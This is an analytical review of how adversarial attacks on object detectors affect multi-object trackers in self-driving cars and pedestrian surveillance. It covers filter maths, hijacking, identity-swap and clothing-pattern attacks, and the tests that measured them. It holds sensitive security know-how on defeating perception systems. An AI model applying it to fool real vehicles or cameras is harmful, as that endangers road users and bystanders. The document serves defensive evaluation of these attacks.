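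A tracker could also use the object's estimated acceleration in its predictions, but that often makes them worse. In *SANDO* (2026), a path planner for robots among moving obstacles estimates acceleration while detections arrive but leaves it out of its predictions. The estimate comes from the second derivative of noisy positions, and any error in it shifts the predicted position by ½ × error × t², whereas the shift from a velocity error grows only in proportion to t. An acceleration estimate wrong by 3 m/s² would misplace a steadily moving car by the same 6 metres in 2 seconds.

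A driverless taxi had a related failure in San Francisco in March 2023, with no attacker involved. A bendy bus pulled out in front of it, and the bus's rear section, which stayed in plain view throughout, blocked the view of its front section. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, although the bus was braking. The taxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (Cruise, *Why we do AV recalls*).

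### When a returning detection no longer matches

Once the detector finds the object again, the tracker must check whether the new box belongs to the old track. SORT requires an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.3 with the predicted box, however long the object went undetected. If the two boxes are the same size, a sideways shift of more than 54% of their width prevents a match, which is just under a metre for a car 1.8 metres wide.

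Errors in distance affect the overlap less. After the two-second gap, the braking car in the table is 14 metres away, but the tracker predicts 20. The car's actual box is larger than the predicted box and contains almost all of it, so the IoU is about 0.49 and the match succeeds. The overlap can be lower for a stop sign, even though the sign doesn't move. When a car approaches the sign at 30 mph from 20 metres away, the area of the sign's box grows ninefold in one second, but SORT's straight-line extrapolation slightly more than doubles it. The IoU is then about 0.25 even if the centres coincide, and a version of SORT that allows such a long gap would start a new track.

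Other trackers widen the matching region as their uncertainty grows. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) introduced DeepSORT, which measures the distance between a detection and a prediction in standard deviations. DeepSORT rejects any detection outside the region that should contain 95% of correct ones. Each box has four coordinates, so a detection that is off in only one can deviate by about 3.1 standard deviations before it is rejected.

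DeepSORT applies the test in pixels, but it works the same way in metres. Suppose the tracker's uncertainty about a car is 0.1 metres in position and 0.5 m/s in velocity when the gap begins. After t seconds, the standard deviation of the predicted position is the square root of 0.1² + (0.5 × t)². The matching region extends 0.4 metres either side of the prediction after 0.2 seconds, 1.6 metres after one second and 3.1 metres after two. For the car braking at 3 m/s², the prediction is off by 0.06, 1.5 and 6 metres at those times, so the car fails to match after a little more than one second. The region here grows roughly in proportion to time, but the braking error grows with the square of time, so the car eventually falls outside the region.

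Designers can allow for manoeuvres by assuming more random acceleration. Blickfeld, a lidar maker, recommends this when a tracker loses fast-moving objects, because it expands the area searched for a match. The default variance in its software is 0.3 m²/s⁴, a standard deviation of 0.55 m/s², so braking at 3 m/s² is more than five times the typical acceleration the filter assumes.

A wider region also takes in more of the wrong detections. Wojke and colleagues point out that when two tracks compete for one detection, measuring distance in standard deviations favours the more uncertain track. Suppose a detection is one metre from a fresh track with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and two metres from a stale track with a standard deviation of one metre. It is 3.3 deviations from the fresh track but only 2 from the stale one, so it is matched to the stale track. DeepSORT therefore matches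 recently detected tracks first. It also compares each detection's appearance with up to 100 stored views of the object, which helps it recover an identity after a long gap. On the pedestrian benchmark MOT16, Wojke and colleagues counted 781 identity switches for DeepSORT, compared with 1,423 for SORT. False positives rose from 8,698 to 12,852, which they attribute partly to DeepSORT keeping unmatched tracks for longer.

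If the returning box fails to match the old track, the tracker starts a new one, and the object must pass the birth threshold again. Meanwhile, the old track may coast. A tracker that reports coasting tracks then lists an object where there is none and omits the real one.

Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022) found in *Observation-Centric SORT* that SORT often loses an object again soon after recovering it, because the velocity estimate is still wrong. Their tracker, OC-SORT, draws a virtual path between the last box before the gap in detections and the first one after it, then reruns the filter along that path. This corrects the velocity only after the object is detected again, so it can't help a planner that has to act during the gap.

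Cao and colleagues also write that a ten-frame gap can shift the estimate by as much as the object's size, even if detections are off by only one pixel. Their formula gives a standard deviation of √2 × T pixels after T frames, or 14 pixels after ten. Nearby pedestrians in their example are about 50 pixels wide, so a full-width shift after ten frames would be unusual. For a box that wide, SORT's overlap test fails at a shift of 27 pixels, which is one standard deviation after 19 frames. Longer gaps do still harm tracking, even when detections are accurate. *Real-Time Multiple Object Tracking* (2017) tested trackers on perfect detections and found that the share of objects they followed fell steeply as they skipped more frames.

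### One box in the wrong place

A miss leaves the estimated velocity alone, but a displaced box changes it. The effect is easiest to calculate for an alpha-beta filter, a simple relative of the Kalman filter with two fixed gains, α and β. In each frame, Δt seconds after the last, it does the following:

- predicted position = old position + old velocity × Δt
- r = detected position − predicted position
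- new position = predicted position + α × r
- new velocity = old velocity + (β / Δt) × r

A Kalman filter recalculates its gains in every frame. If detections arrive regularly and the noise settings stay the same, the gains settle to constant values and the filter behaves like a fixed-gain filter.

With α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and 30 frames per second, a single box displaced by 1 metre moves the position estimate by 0.3 metres and the velocity estimate by 0.05 × 30 × 1 = 1.5 m/s. The filter smooths the position error, but the velocity changes a good deal because the filter treats the displacement as motion that took place within a thirtieth of a second.

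The effect of that one bad box depends on the detections in the next frames. The table shows the errors it causes in a previously accurate track, first if every later detection is correct and then if the detector misses the object in every later frame.

| Frames after the bad box | Position error, correct detections | Velocity error, correct detections | Position error, no detections | Velocity error, no detections |
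|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.98 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 | 0.15 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 5 | 0.08 m | −0.16 m/s | 0.55 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 10 | −0.01 m | −0.34 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 20 | −0.01 m | −0.03 m/s | 1.30 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 m | 1.5 m/s |

After one bad box, correct detections remove most of the position error in five frames. The velocity estimate overshoots slightly in the other direction and is within 0.1 m/s of the true value after 17 frames, a little over half a second. If no detections follow the bad box, the velocity error of 1.5 m/s persists and moves the track another 5 centimetres off in each frame. After two seconds the track is 3.3 metres off, most of the width of a lane.

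Several displaced boxes in a row cause larger errors than a single one. If five consecutive boxes are off by one metre in the same direction, the position estimate shifts by almost the whole metre and the velocity error reaches 3.3 m/s. Even a brief velocity error can matter if the planner extrapolates from it. If a car seems to drift sideways at 1.5 m/s, the planner will predict that it will be 3 metres over in two seconds, possibly in the self-driving vehicle's own lane. Some attacks designed around the tracker deliberately exploit this extrapolation.

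A track can also drift by accident when an object disappears gradually. *Mesh-SORT* (2023) describes boxes that change size sharply as something begins to cover the object. The change enters the Kalman filter's velocity estimate as if it were motion, and the error grows once the object is fully hidden. *Mesh-SORT* therefore stores the velocity from a few frames earlier and uses that for coasting. *RobMOT* (2024) reports that noisy detections cause similar drift in the tracks of occluded objects in lidar tracking. A patch that distorts a car's box for a frame or two before hiding the car could have the same effect, and a test that counts only misses would not record those frames as successes.

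### How much noise the designer assumes

The gains depend on how noisy the designer expects the detector to be. A designer who expects accelerations of about 3 m/s² and detector errors of about 5 centimetres would choose gains of about 0.3 and 0.05. If the expected detector error is 50 centimetres instead, the best gains fall to about 0.11 and 0.006, and the same displaced box moves the position by 11 centimetres and changes the velocity by only 0.19 m/s.

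The filter that provides this protection also responds more slowly to real changes. If the car ahead brakes steadily at 3 m/s² in full view, the first filter's speed estimate lags by about 0.5 m/s and the second's by about 1.7 m/s. If a gap then begins, the track coasts with that extra error. Over two seconds, the lag adds about 1 metre to the 6-metre position error for the first filter and more than 3 metres for the second.

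Unlike a fixed-gain filter, a Kalman filter gives more weight to the first detection after a gap, because its uncertainty grows while detections are missing. If the prediction's standard deviation has reached 1 metre and the detector's is 0.1 metres, the gain K is 0.99, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the new box. This speeds up recovery when the box is right, but it also passes almost all of a displaced box's error into the track.

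Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes several safeguards against bad measurements in Baidu's lidar tracker. The tracker limits how much a single measurement can change its estimate, and each update also depends on how well the detection matched the track. The tracker measures velocity from the shifts of the box's centre, its corners and an anchor point, because the three are unlikely to fail at once. However, an attack that moves the entire box consistently would shift all three measurements.

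The tracker filters the size of the box separately. In the version that Jia and colleagues took from Apollo, each detection moves the track's width and length halfway to the detected values. One box that is 20% too narrow makes the track 10% too narrow, and three correct boxes then reduce the error to about 1%.

### Smoothing the class label

A tracker can also smooth the object's class. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (Li, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an object keeps one class throughout its track and takes a majority vote over its per-frame labels. A brief misclassification then leaves the label unchanged. If the vote covers the last 30 frames, an attack must make the detector give the same wrong class in at least 16 of them. If it covers the entire track and the first 100 frames were correct, the attack needs 101 such frames.

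A majority vote depends on the share of frames that are misclassified, whether or not they are consecutive. If frames are independent, an attack that causes the same misclassification in 30% of them changes the result of a 30-frame vote 0.6% of the time, and one that succeeds in 70% changes it 98% of the time. The per-frame rate therefore overstates the effect of the weaker attack and understates that of the stronger one.

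Apollo uses a statistical model that weighs each frame's class probabilities against the learned probability that a label changes between frames. Suppose, for example, that the model gives a change a probability of 1%, and that in each attacked frame the detector favours "truck" over "car" by four to one. The label changes once the combined odds for "truck" exceed the 99-to-one odds against a change. Three attacked frames give combined odds of 64 to one and four give 256 to one, so the label changes in the fourth frame. If the detector favours "truck" by nine to one, the label changes in the third. The label does not become harder to change as the track gets older, as it would with a vote over the whole track.

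Labelling a van as a bus may do no harm because, as Li and colleagues note, the van's path is just as useful for avoiding a collision. The error does more harm if other parts of the software depend on the label. Many trackers match detections only to tracks of the same class, so a misclassified car counts as a miss for its own track and may start a second one. When Li and colleagues added this restriction to their tracker, its association score fell from 33.5 to 27.4 on TAO, a dataset with hundreds of object classes. On BDD100K, a driving dataset with eight classes, overall tracking accuracy fell only from 37.3 to 36.6.

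The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that serious errors can occur while a system keeps tracking an object. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision. But it switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier tracking history to predict her path, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It identified her as being in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

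Nobody attacked the car, and its main sensor was lidar rather than a camera. Other failures also contributed, including a distracted operator and a design that suppressed braking for one second. Still, a test that counted only missed detections would have recorded no errors in those 5.6 seconds. The NTSB reports that Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

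### The five parts of an object's state

A track's existence, position, velocity, class and identity follow different rules, and the number of frames needed to change each one varies widely. A claim that an attack did or did not affect a track should therefore specify which of these it refers to. The table uses the settings from the examples above.

| Part of the state | What it takes to change it |
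|---|---|
| Existence | 6 misses in a row under Apollo's threshold (0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second), 60 under the two-second rule at 30 frames per second |
| Position | One displaced box moves it by 30% of the displacement, five in a row by nearly all of it; a gap changes it only if the object manoeuvres or the velocity was already wrong |
| Velocity | One box displaced by 1 metre changes it by 1.5 m/s; a gap leaves the estimate fixed while the real velocity may change |
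| Class | 3 or 4 misclassified frames under the Apollo-style rule, 16 out of 30 under a majority vote |
| Identity | A gap long enough for the returning box to miss its old track, about one second for the braking car; or another object's box that matches better |

The older Autoware Foundation manual lists separate settings for whether the tracker should rely on each sensor input's estimate of an object's existence, size and class. An engineer can therefore accept a detector's boxes while ignoring its class labels.

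A patch that hides a car in five frames out of every six never deletes a track with R = 6, because the alpha-beta filter above still receives a correct box every 0.2 seconds. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the filter's predictions settle at about 0.4 metres off just before each new detection, compared with 0.07 metres without the attack, and its speed estimate is never off by more than about 0.9 m/s. The patch's per-frame success rate of 83% greatly overstates the harm to every part of that track. An attack that displaces a single box by 1 metre in a ten-second clip has a per-frame success rate of only 0.3%, but if the detector then loses the car for two seconds, the track ends up 3.3 metres from where it should be.

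## Recorded-video tests of attacks aimed only at the detector

Recorded video can show where an object's box lands when the detector finds it again, which calculations can't. Jia and colleagues ran the first such test, which gave rise to the claim that fooling a detector rarely changes the tracks. Later tests produced far more damage, mainly because they used crowded scenes, kept the attack going longer, or flooded the tracker with false boxes.

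### Erasing a car in 20 clips

Jia and colleagues drew 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a dashcam video dataset, and picked 20 of them by hand. The target was a parked car in ten clips and a car driving ahead in the other ten. They altered the recording only within a small marked area on the back of each target. YOLOv3 detected the cars, and a tracker with a Kalman filter and overlap matching followed them at 30 frames per second. The tests used two settings, R = 60 with H = 6 and R = 5 with H = 2.

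Jia and colleagues compared their tracker-aware attack, which they call tracker hijacking, with a detector-only patch attack that Zhenyu Zhong and colleagues had presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. The detector-only attack tries to keep the detector from detecting the car in every frame. Hijacking also suppresses the car's detection, but it first adds a false box of similar shape, shifted as far to one side as possible while still matching the car's track. The false box gives the track a false velocity, which moves it away from the car.

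Hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it fooled three consecutive frames, and 30% or 50% of the time when it fooled one, depending on the level of detector noise set in the tracker's filter. The detector-only attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it fooled enough consecutive frames for the tracker to delete the car's track. Hijacking needs a false box only in the first attacked frame and can hide the car after that, so that one displaced box may account for most of the difference.

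An attack counted as a success if the car's box no longer matched any existing track once the attack had stopped. By this definition, hiding the car for R frames always succeeds. With R = 5, hiding takes five frames, only two more than hijacking needs. Hijacking's large advantage therefore depends on setting R to 60.

Some erasures worked before R because the car carrying the camera turned while the target was hidden. The tracker kept predicting the target's old path across the image, so the returning box was away from the predicted position. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead spans about 5 degrees of the camera's view. If the camera starts turning at 10 degrees per second when the target disappears, the prediction is off by more than 54% of the target's width after about 0.28 seconds, or 8 frames, which is enough to fail SORT's overlap test. The 25% figure therefore partly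 reflects how often the drivers in these clips turned.

A May 2019 preprint of the paper stated that a detector-only attack must fool R consecutive frames "to guarantee success". Jia and colleagues dropped those three words from the final version, which makes R sound like a minimum even though the same paragraph reports successes with fewer frames. The experiment varied how many consecutive frames an attack fooled, not the share of frames in which a patch works, so it did not test the 98% requirement.

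The definition of success also excludes what happens while the attack is running. If a patch hides a braking car for 59 frames and the car then rejoins its track, the test counts the attack as a failure, even if the predicted position was metres off by the end of the gap.

Five successes in 20 clips is a 25% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%. That interval doesn't account for selection. Jia and colleagues hand-picked clips that suited their two hijacking scenarios, moving a parked car's track into the road and moving a leading car's track out of it. They tested only one detector and one tracker design, and they didn't test a printed patch from a moving car. The clips show that when a car briefly goes undetected on an open road, its track usually stays usable, but the 25% figure is too uncertain to serve as a general success rate.

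### Hiding one person in a crowd

Hiding attacks work much better when people overlap. In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a new tracker-aware attack with two baselines, a hiding attack and Jia's hijacking attack. They tested two trackers, FairMOT and ByteTrack, on three public sets of pedestrian video. They defined success much as the Berkeley Deep Drive test did. They attacked at most 20 frames per person, fewer than the 30 or so for which these trackers typically keep a lost track.

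| Share of attacks that succeeded | Hiding only, FairMOT | Hijacking, FairMOT | Hiding only, ByteTrack | Hijacking, ByteTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| MOT20 (dense crowds) | 84.0% | 84.0% | 61.9% | 58.7% |

The successful hiding attacks needed only about 6 to 8 frames on average. Hijacking did no better than hiding, so these tests did not reproduce the fourfold gap found in the car test.

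The likely reason is that the hidden person is close to someone else. Lin and colleagues attacked only people who had been in view for at least ten frames and whose box overlapped another person's with an IoU above 0.2. Hiding one of the two people leaves one box for two tracks, and the tracker can assign it to the wrong track. A lone car that reappears on an open road usually has no other track nearby that could take its box.

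These results overstate what an ordinary patch could do. The hiding attack targeted the detector, but it was timed to begin when two people overlapped, which is when the tracker is weak. A printed pattern can't be timed this way, although a person walking through a crowd will overlap with others many times by chance. About 80% of the people in most of the videos met the overlap condition at some point, and about 90% did in MOT20.

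Lin and colleagues nevertheless call hiding "quite inefficient" because its success rate rarely reached 90%, even with 20 attacked frames. Its success rates were still high compared with the 25% in the car test, although the attack never came close to the death threshold.

### Clothing trained for long runs

Most patches are trained on separate images, so their training doesn't reward consecutive misses. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a clothing pattern designed to produce them. The pattern hides pedestrians from cameras mounted above roads. During training, the penalty for a detection grows with the number of consecutive frames just before it in which the detector missed the person. However, each training sequence has only eight frames, so the training can't directly reward longer runs of misses.

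The researchers tested the pattern at a simulated junction with a camera 4.5 metres above the ground. Against YOLOv2, the longest run of misses in each video had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. These would last about 0.44 and 1.2 seconds at 25 frames per second, the rate given for the researchers' physical camera. They give no frame rate for the simulation.

A run of 11 frames would delete an established track under the thresholds of SORT (2), Autoware.AI (5) and Apollo (6). The attack was trained specifically for long runs, but even its longest run falls just short of the one-second thresholds of Roboflow (30 by default), DeepSORT (31) and ByteTrack (31), and is less than half the threshold of 60 that Jia and colleagues used.

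It is less clear whether the special training lengthened the runs. In a test on separate images, the pattern hid people from YOLOv2 in 89.7% of cases. If frames were independent, that rate would give runs averaging about 10 frames, and the longest run in a video would normally exceed that average. When Huang and colleagues added the penalty to their basic method, the per-frame success rate against YOLOv5 rose from 82.8% to 85.4%, but they did not report the effect on run length.

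They also compared the new pattern with AdvReal, an earlier clothing pattern, on whole trackers. The first three result columns below show their success rate for tracking, and the last three show the longest loss, in frames.

| Tracker | Normal clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial | Longest loss, normal clothing | Longest loss, AdvReal | Longest loss, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 28.6% | 56.7% | 10 | 39 | 74 |
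| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 61.5% | 89.5% | 8 | 17 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 36.9% | 29.2% | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The paper gives no formula for the success rate, but all four figures for normal clothing are multiples of 1/130. This suggests that each clip has 130 frames (about 5 seconds at 25 frames per second) and that the rate is the share of those frames in which the tracker loses the person.

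DeepSORT's longest loss lasted 74 frames, compared with 29 for the detector. The birth threshold could explain the difference. The person wears the pattern from the first frame, and at a 90% miss rate DeepSORT would need 1,110 frames on average to confirm a track, so scattered detections would do little to end the loss. The paper does not name the detector that supplied the boxes for this test, so a more easily fooled detector is another possible explanation.

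ByteTrack's loss of 89.5% nearly equals the pattern's per-frame success against YOLOv2, as expected, because ByteTrack does not report coasting tracks. Huang and colleagues argue that the pattern pushes confidence scores too low for ByteTrack to recover the person, but ByteTrack's default minimum of 0.6 for opening a new track fits the result better. The average score at the junction was 0.22, which is below that minimum but above the 0.1 that ByteTrack accepts by default for an existing track.

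AdvReal broke DeepSORT's tracks an average of 22.4 times, compared with 5.3 for AdvSerial, yet AdvSerial caused twice the total loss. This fits the idea that long runs of missed detections do more harm than flickering. However, AdvReal hid people from YOLOv2 in only 54.1% of cases in the image test, so AdvSerial's greater harm could reflect its higher per-frame success rate as well as its longer runs.

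QDTrack, which matches objects by learned similarity in appearance, was affected much less. Its longest loss did not increase, and AdvReal disrupted it more than AdvSerial. Huang and colleagues attribute its resistance to its use of information from earlier frames. The detector may also have mattered, since QDTrack normally uses Faster R-CNN rather than a YOLO model. In one of their tests, patterns trained on YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN in only 3.8% to 29.9% of cases, though the figure for AdvSerial was 79.2% in another test. SiamRPN++ follows a stored image of its target without a detector, and neither pattern had much effect on it.

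The researchers also tested Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines frames. The attack success rate rose from 36.0% without any pattern to 65.8% with AdvSerial, which they attribute to misses that stay consistent over time. But AdvTshirt, a 2020 pattern made without their special training, scored 64.6% in the same test. They concede that their method may be vulnerable to "aggressive temporal smoothing or multi-frame fusion".

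The results for real garments are detection rates by posture, not the lengths of runs of missed frames. YOLOv5 detected a standing person in 8.7% of frames and a walking person in 35.6%. If detections were independent from frame to frame, at 25 frames per second DeepSORT would delete a standing person's track after about 7 seconds on average and a walking person's after about 27 hours. With Apollo's six-frame threshold, the walking person's track would last 1.5 seconds on average.

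### Flooding the tracker with false boxes

Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Jia and colleagues, writing that "perturbing the object detector alone is sufficient to compromise the tracking system". They generated video in CARLA, a driving simulator, and attacked 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. They ran four trackers (SORT, DeepSORT, StrongSORT and OC-SORT) on bounding boxes from two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4.

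The main measure was HOTA, a tracking score that combines how well a system detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. The choice of tracker made little difference, although DeepSORT's default death threshold is many times longer than SORT's.

The attack adds small changes to the entire camera image, so the attacker needs access to the video feed. It raises the detector's confidence in all its candidate boxes and shrinks them, so the detector outputs many more boxes. A long death threshold does not protect the tracker from these extra boxes, and false ones that recur in nearly the same place will pass the birth threshold.

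The attack takes one optimisation step per frame and carries the result forward, so it needs time to build up. Wu and colleagues report that false boxes were rare in the first frames and left tracking largely unaffected. Their findings therefore conflict less with those of Jia and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. Jia and colleagues hide a single car, mostly for a short time, and check whether it keeps its track, while Wu and colleagues add false objects for 300 frames and score everything the tracker reports. Both results are consistent with a tracker that tolerates brief errors and fails under sustained ones.

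MOTA, another reported score, puts a lower bound on the number of false boxes. It starts at 100% and subtracts every miss, false box and identity switch as a share of real-object appearances. The worst result was −772.6%, or about 8.7 errors per appearance. At most one of those can be a miss or an identity switch, so the tracker accepted at least 7.7 false boxes per appearance on average.

This many false boxes would lower HOTA even if no real car lost its track. A tracker that followed every real car perfectly but also reported 8.7 false boxes per car would have a MOTA of −773% and a HOTA of about 32%. The unattacked trackers were already far from perfect, so false boxes could account for much of the fall to 15%. Wu and colleagues show that an attack on the detector can make the tracker's output useless, but their averages do not show how often the tracker lost a real car.

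Tests that report the two parts of HOTA separately have mixed results on this point. One set, *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, covers 20 simulated videos and comes from Armory, a software package for testing attacks on machine learning. The other is in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), which uses Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes, as a baseline on the crowded MOT20 videos.

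| Attack and tracker | Detection accuracy | Association accuracy | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch, Armory | 49% → 18% | 62% → 57% | 55% → 32% |
| Robust DPatch, Armory | 49% → 39% | 62% → 59% | 55% → 48% |
| Daedalus, MOTR | 41% → 42% | 76% → 44% | 55% → 42% |
| Daedalus, MOTRv2 | 45% → 24% | 81% → 37% | 60% → 29% |

In Armory's tests, the drop in HOTA came almost entirely from worse detection. Association accuracy fell from 62% to 57%, which alone would have lowered HOTA only from 55% to about 53%. The tracker mostly preserved the identities of the objects it still found.

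MOTR shows the reverse: its detection accuracy didn't change, but its association got much worse. MOTR and MOTRv2 are neural networks that carry a learned description of each object from one frame to the next, without a separate Kalman filter and matching step. An attack on their detections can therefore also corrupt their memory of the objects. But trackers with this design don't always lose much accuracy. Daedalus lowered HOTA only from 70% to 63% on MeMOTR, a related tracker with a longer memory.

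### What a recording leaves out

In a recording, the camera follows the same path whatever the tracker reports. For this reason, *AVATAR*, a framework for testing patches in simulation, ranks recorded frames below live simulation, though above separate images. Wu and colleagues took their video from a driving simulator, but they scored only the tracks and did not use them to steer a car.

A real car's response would change the conditions of the attack. If the software loses a stopped car ahead and fails to brake, the camera gets closer and the patch appears at a different size and angle. The RP2 sticker's success rate, for example, was much lower near the stop sign than at a distance. The detector might find the stopped car again as the camera approaches, and whether that leaves enough room to stop depends on the speed and the brakes. A false obstacle could instead prolong the attack, because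 a car that slows down for it stays longer at the distance where the attack works.

A lost track in a recording also doesn't show how serious the loss would be on the road. Suppose a patch hides a car for three frames and the returning box fails to match its old track. With H = 6, no confirmed track follows the car for about nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. In the earlier braking example, a gap of that length hardly changed how hard the following car had to brake. Jia and colleagues name emergency stops and rear-end crashes as possible results of hijacking, but their clips can't show either one.

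*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of security research on self-driving software, explains that an attack on an AI component becomes an attack on the vehicle only if the attacker can produce the necessary input in the physical world and the component's error affects the whole system. Digitally altering recorded video tests neither condition. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that two safety standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, also stress the connection between a model's errors and failures of the whole system.

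The fixed path matters less for the clothing attack, because a camera on a pole doesn't move when the tracker loses a pedestrian. For surveillance, the longest time that the tracker loses a pedestrian in a recording is already close to the harm an operator cares about.

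## Recorded-video tests of attacks designed around the tracker

Tracker-aware attacks are designed around how detection errors affect tracks, so they may need very few errors. In the car clips that Jia and colleagues used, hijacking worked nearly every time after three fooled frames. Later attacks did similar damage to whole crowds of pedestrians at once, and two kinds of attack did so while the detector still found everyone. However, most of this damage is to identity, meaning that the tracker still has a box on each person but the box's ID number has changed.

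### Several false boxes for each real one

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *F&F Attack*, combined missed detections with false ones. In each attacked frame, the detector misses the real box around a person and reports several false boxes nearby. The tracker assigns one false box to the person's existing track and starts new tracks from the rest. When the attack stops and the real box returns, the tracker can match it to any of these tracks. If it chooses a new one, the person has a new identity from then on.

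The researchers cut two sets of pedestrian video, MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20, into 30-frame clips. They attacked each clip once and counted the people whose tracker-assigned identity had changed just afterwards. CenterTrack, one of the three trackers, estimates how far each object has moved since the last frame and does not use a Kalman filter.

| Share of people whose identity changed | Frames attacked | Hiding only | False boxes only (Daedalus) | Hijacking | F&F |
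|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterTrack, MOT17 | 1 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 25.1% | 74.4% |
| ByteTrack, MOT17 | 3 | 3.5% | 51.2% | 68.2% | 85.0% |
| SORT, MOT17 | 3 | 4.0% | 8.5% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| CenterTrack, MOT20 | 1 | 0.6% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 75.1% |
| ByteTrack, MOT20 | 3 | 0.4% | 81.0% | 58.0% | 88.6% |
| SORT, MOT20 | 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 58.9% | 87.6% |

F&F fooled three frames out of 30, a per-frame success rate of 10%, yet it changed the identities of 78% to 89% of the people tracked by ByteTrack and SORT. With CenterTrack, fooling a single frame changed the identities of about three people in four. CenterTrack starts new tracks immediately, so each returning person could be matched to any of four tracks. If all four are equally likely, the person should lose their original identity three times out of four, which is consistent with the result.

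Hiding people for the same number of frames had almost no effect, which supports the usual claim that detector-only attacks do little harm to tracking. The rates are far below the 62% to 93% that Lin and colleagues measured when hiding one person at a time beside someone else. If the attack in the table hid everyone at once, tracks had no neighbour's box to take by mistake, which could explain the lower rates.

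The 4.0% and 0.8% for SORT also depend on the version of the program. Zhou and colleagues used the copy that comes with ByteTrack, and this copy keeps lost tracks for longer. Under Bewley's default settings, hiding people for three frames would have given all of them new identities.

F&F also depends on the birth threshold. The versions of ByteTrack and SORT in these tests put a new track on probation for one frame, and the attack became much more effective when it lasted at least two frames. A tracker that waited for six detections would probably force the attacker to fool more frames, but the researchers didn't test one. They altered the recordings digitally, with full knowledge of the detector, and left a physical version to future work.

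### Trackers that remember appearance

F&F nearly failed against FairMOT, a tracker that also compares what people look like. In *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack*, Zhou and colleagues report that three attacked frames changed only 4.65% of identities. After each match, FairMOT updates its record of a person's appearance as follows:

new record = 0.9 × old record + 0.1 × latest appearance

After three false boxes, the original appearance still makes up 0.9³, or 73%, of the record, so the old track remains the best match when the person's real box returns. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.5, which leaves only 12.5% of the original after three frames, raised the success rate to 58.25%. With the weight kept at 0.9, an extended attack succeeded 51.14% of the time by making the false boxes similar to the real person in FairMOT's appearance comparison.

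Smoothing the appearance record therefore defends well against an attack that ignores appearance, but only weakly against one that includes it. Heavier smoothing also makes the record slower to adjust when a person turns round or walks into shade.

The tracklet-switch attack by Lin and colleagues does much better against FairMOT because it starts when two people overlap, then makes the tracker swap their identities. In tests of FairMOT and ByteTrack on three sets of videos, it succeeded for 90% to 96% of the people it targeted, and successful attacks took 3.5 to 4.7 frames on average. Against FairMOT, only 14% to 19% of attacks succeeded within one frame.

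Without its direct attack on appearance, the attack still succeeded 90.0% of the time against FairMOT on MOT17, compared with 91.0% for the full version. FairMOT reads a person's appearance at the point where the detector places the centre of the box, so moving that point towards a neighbour probably makes the tracker read the neighbour's appearance as well.

Much of the attack's success comes from its timing. Plain hiding with the same timing did almost as well against FairMOT on the oldest videos (92.8%, compared with 93.3%), but it did 33 points worse against ByteTrack in dense crowds. Offline trackers can process a whole recording and repair such swaps later, as Lin and colleagues note, but a car needs its tracking results immediately.

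### Swapping identities without moving a box

*BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2024) attacks the tracker's appearance record by altering five frames. The first three add misleading entries to the views that DeepSORT and similar trackers store of two people, without changing the identities the tracker assigns them. The last two cause the tracker to match each person to the other's track. From then on, each person's normal appearance fits the wrong track, so the swap persists in unaltered video.

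During the attack, the detector reported 0.92 boxes per real person, compared with 0.93 normally, so a test that counts missed or false boxes would show almost no attack success. F&F raised the count to 3.1, which a simple check for sudden jumps in the number of detections might catch.

Shin and colleagues measured the damage with IDF1, a score for how consistently each person keeps the correct identity. With the detector YOLOX, IDF1 fell from 79.8% to 58.0% for DeepSORT, from 75.4% to 61.8% for StrongSORT and from 71.8% to 57.8% for a third tracker, MOTDT. With another detector, DETR, StrongSORT's score fell only from 53.3% to 52.5%.

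They also found a simple counter to the earlier attacks. F&F drags the track away from the person, so the returning box may fall outside the region in which DeepSORT accepts a match. Widening the region lets the box rejoin its old track and, in these tests, hardly affected accuracy on clean video.

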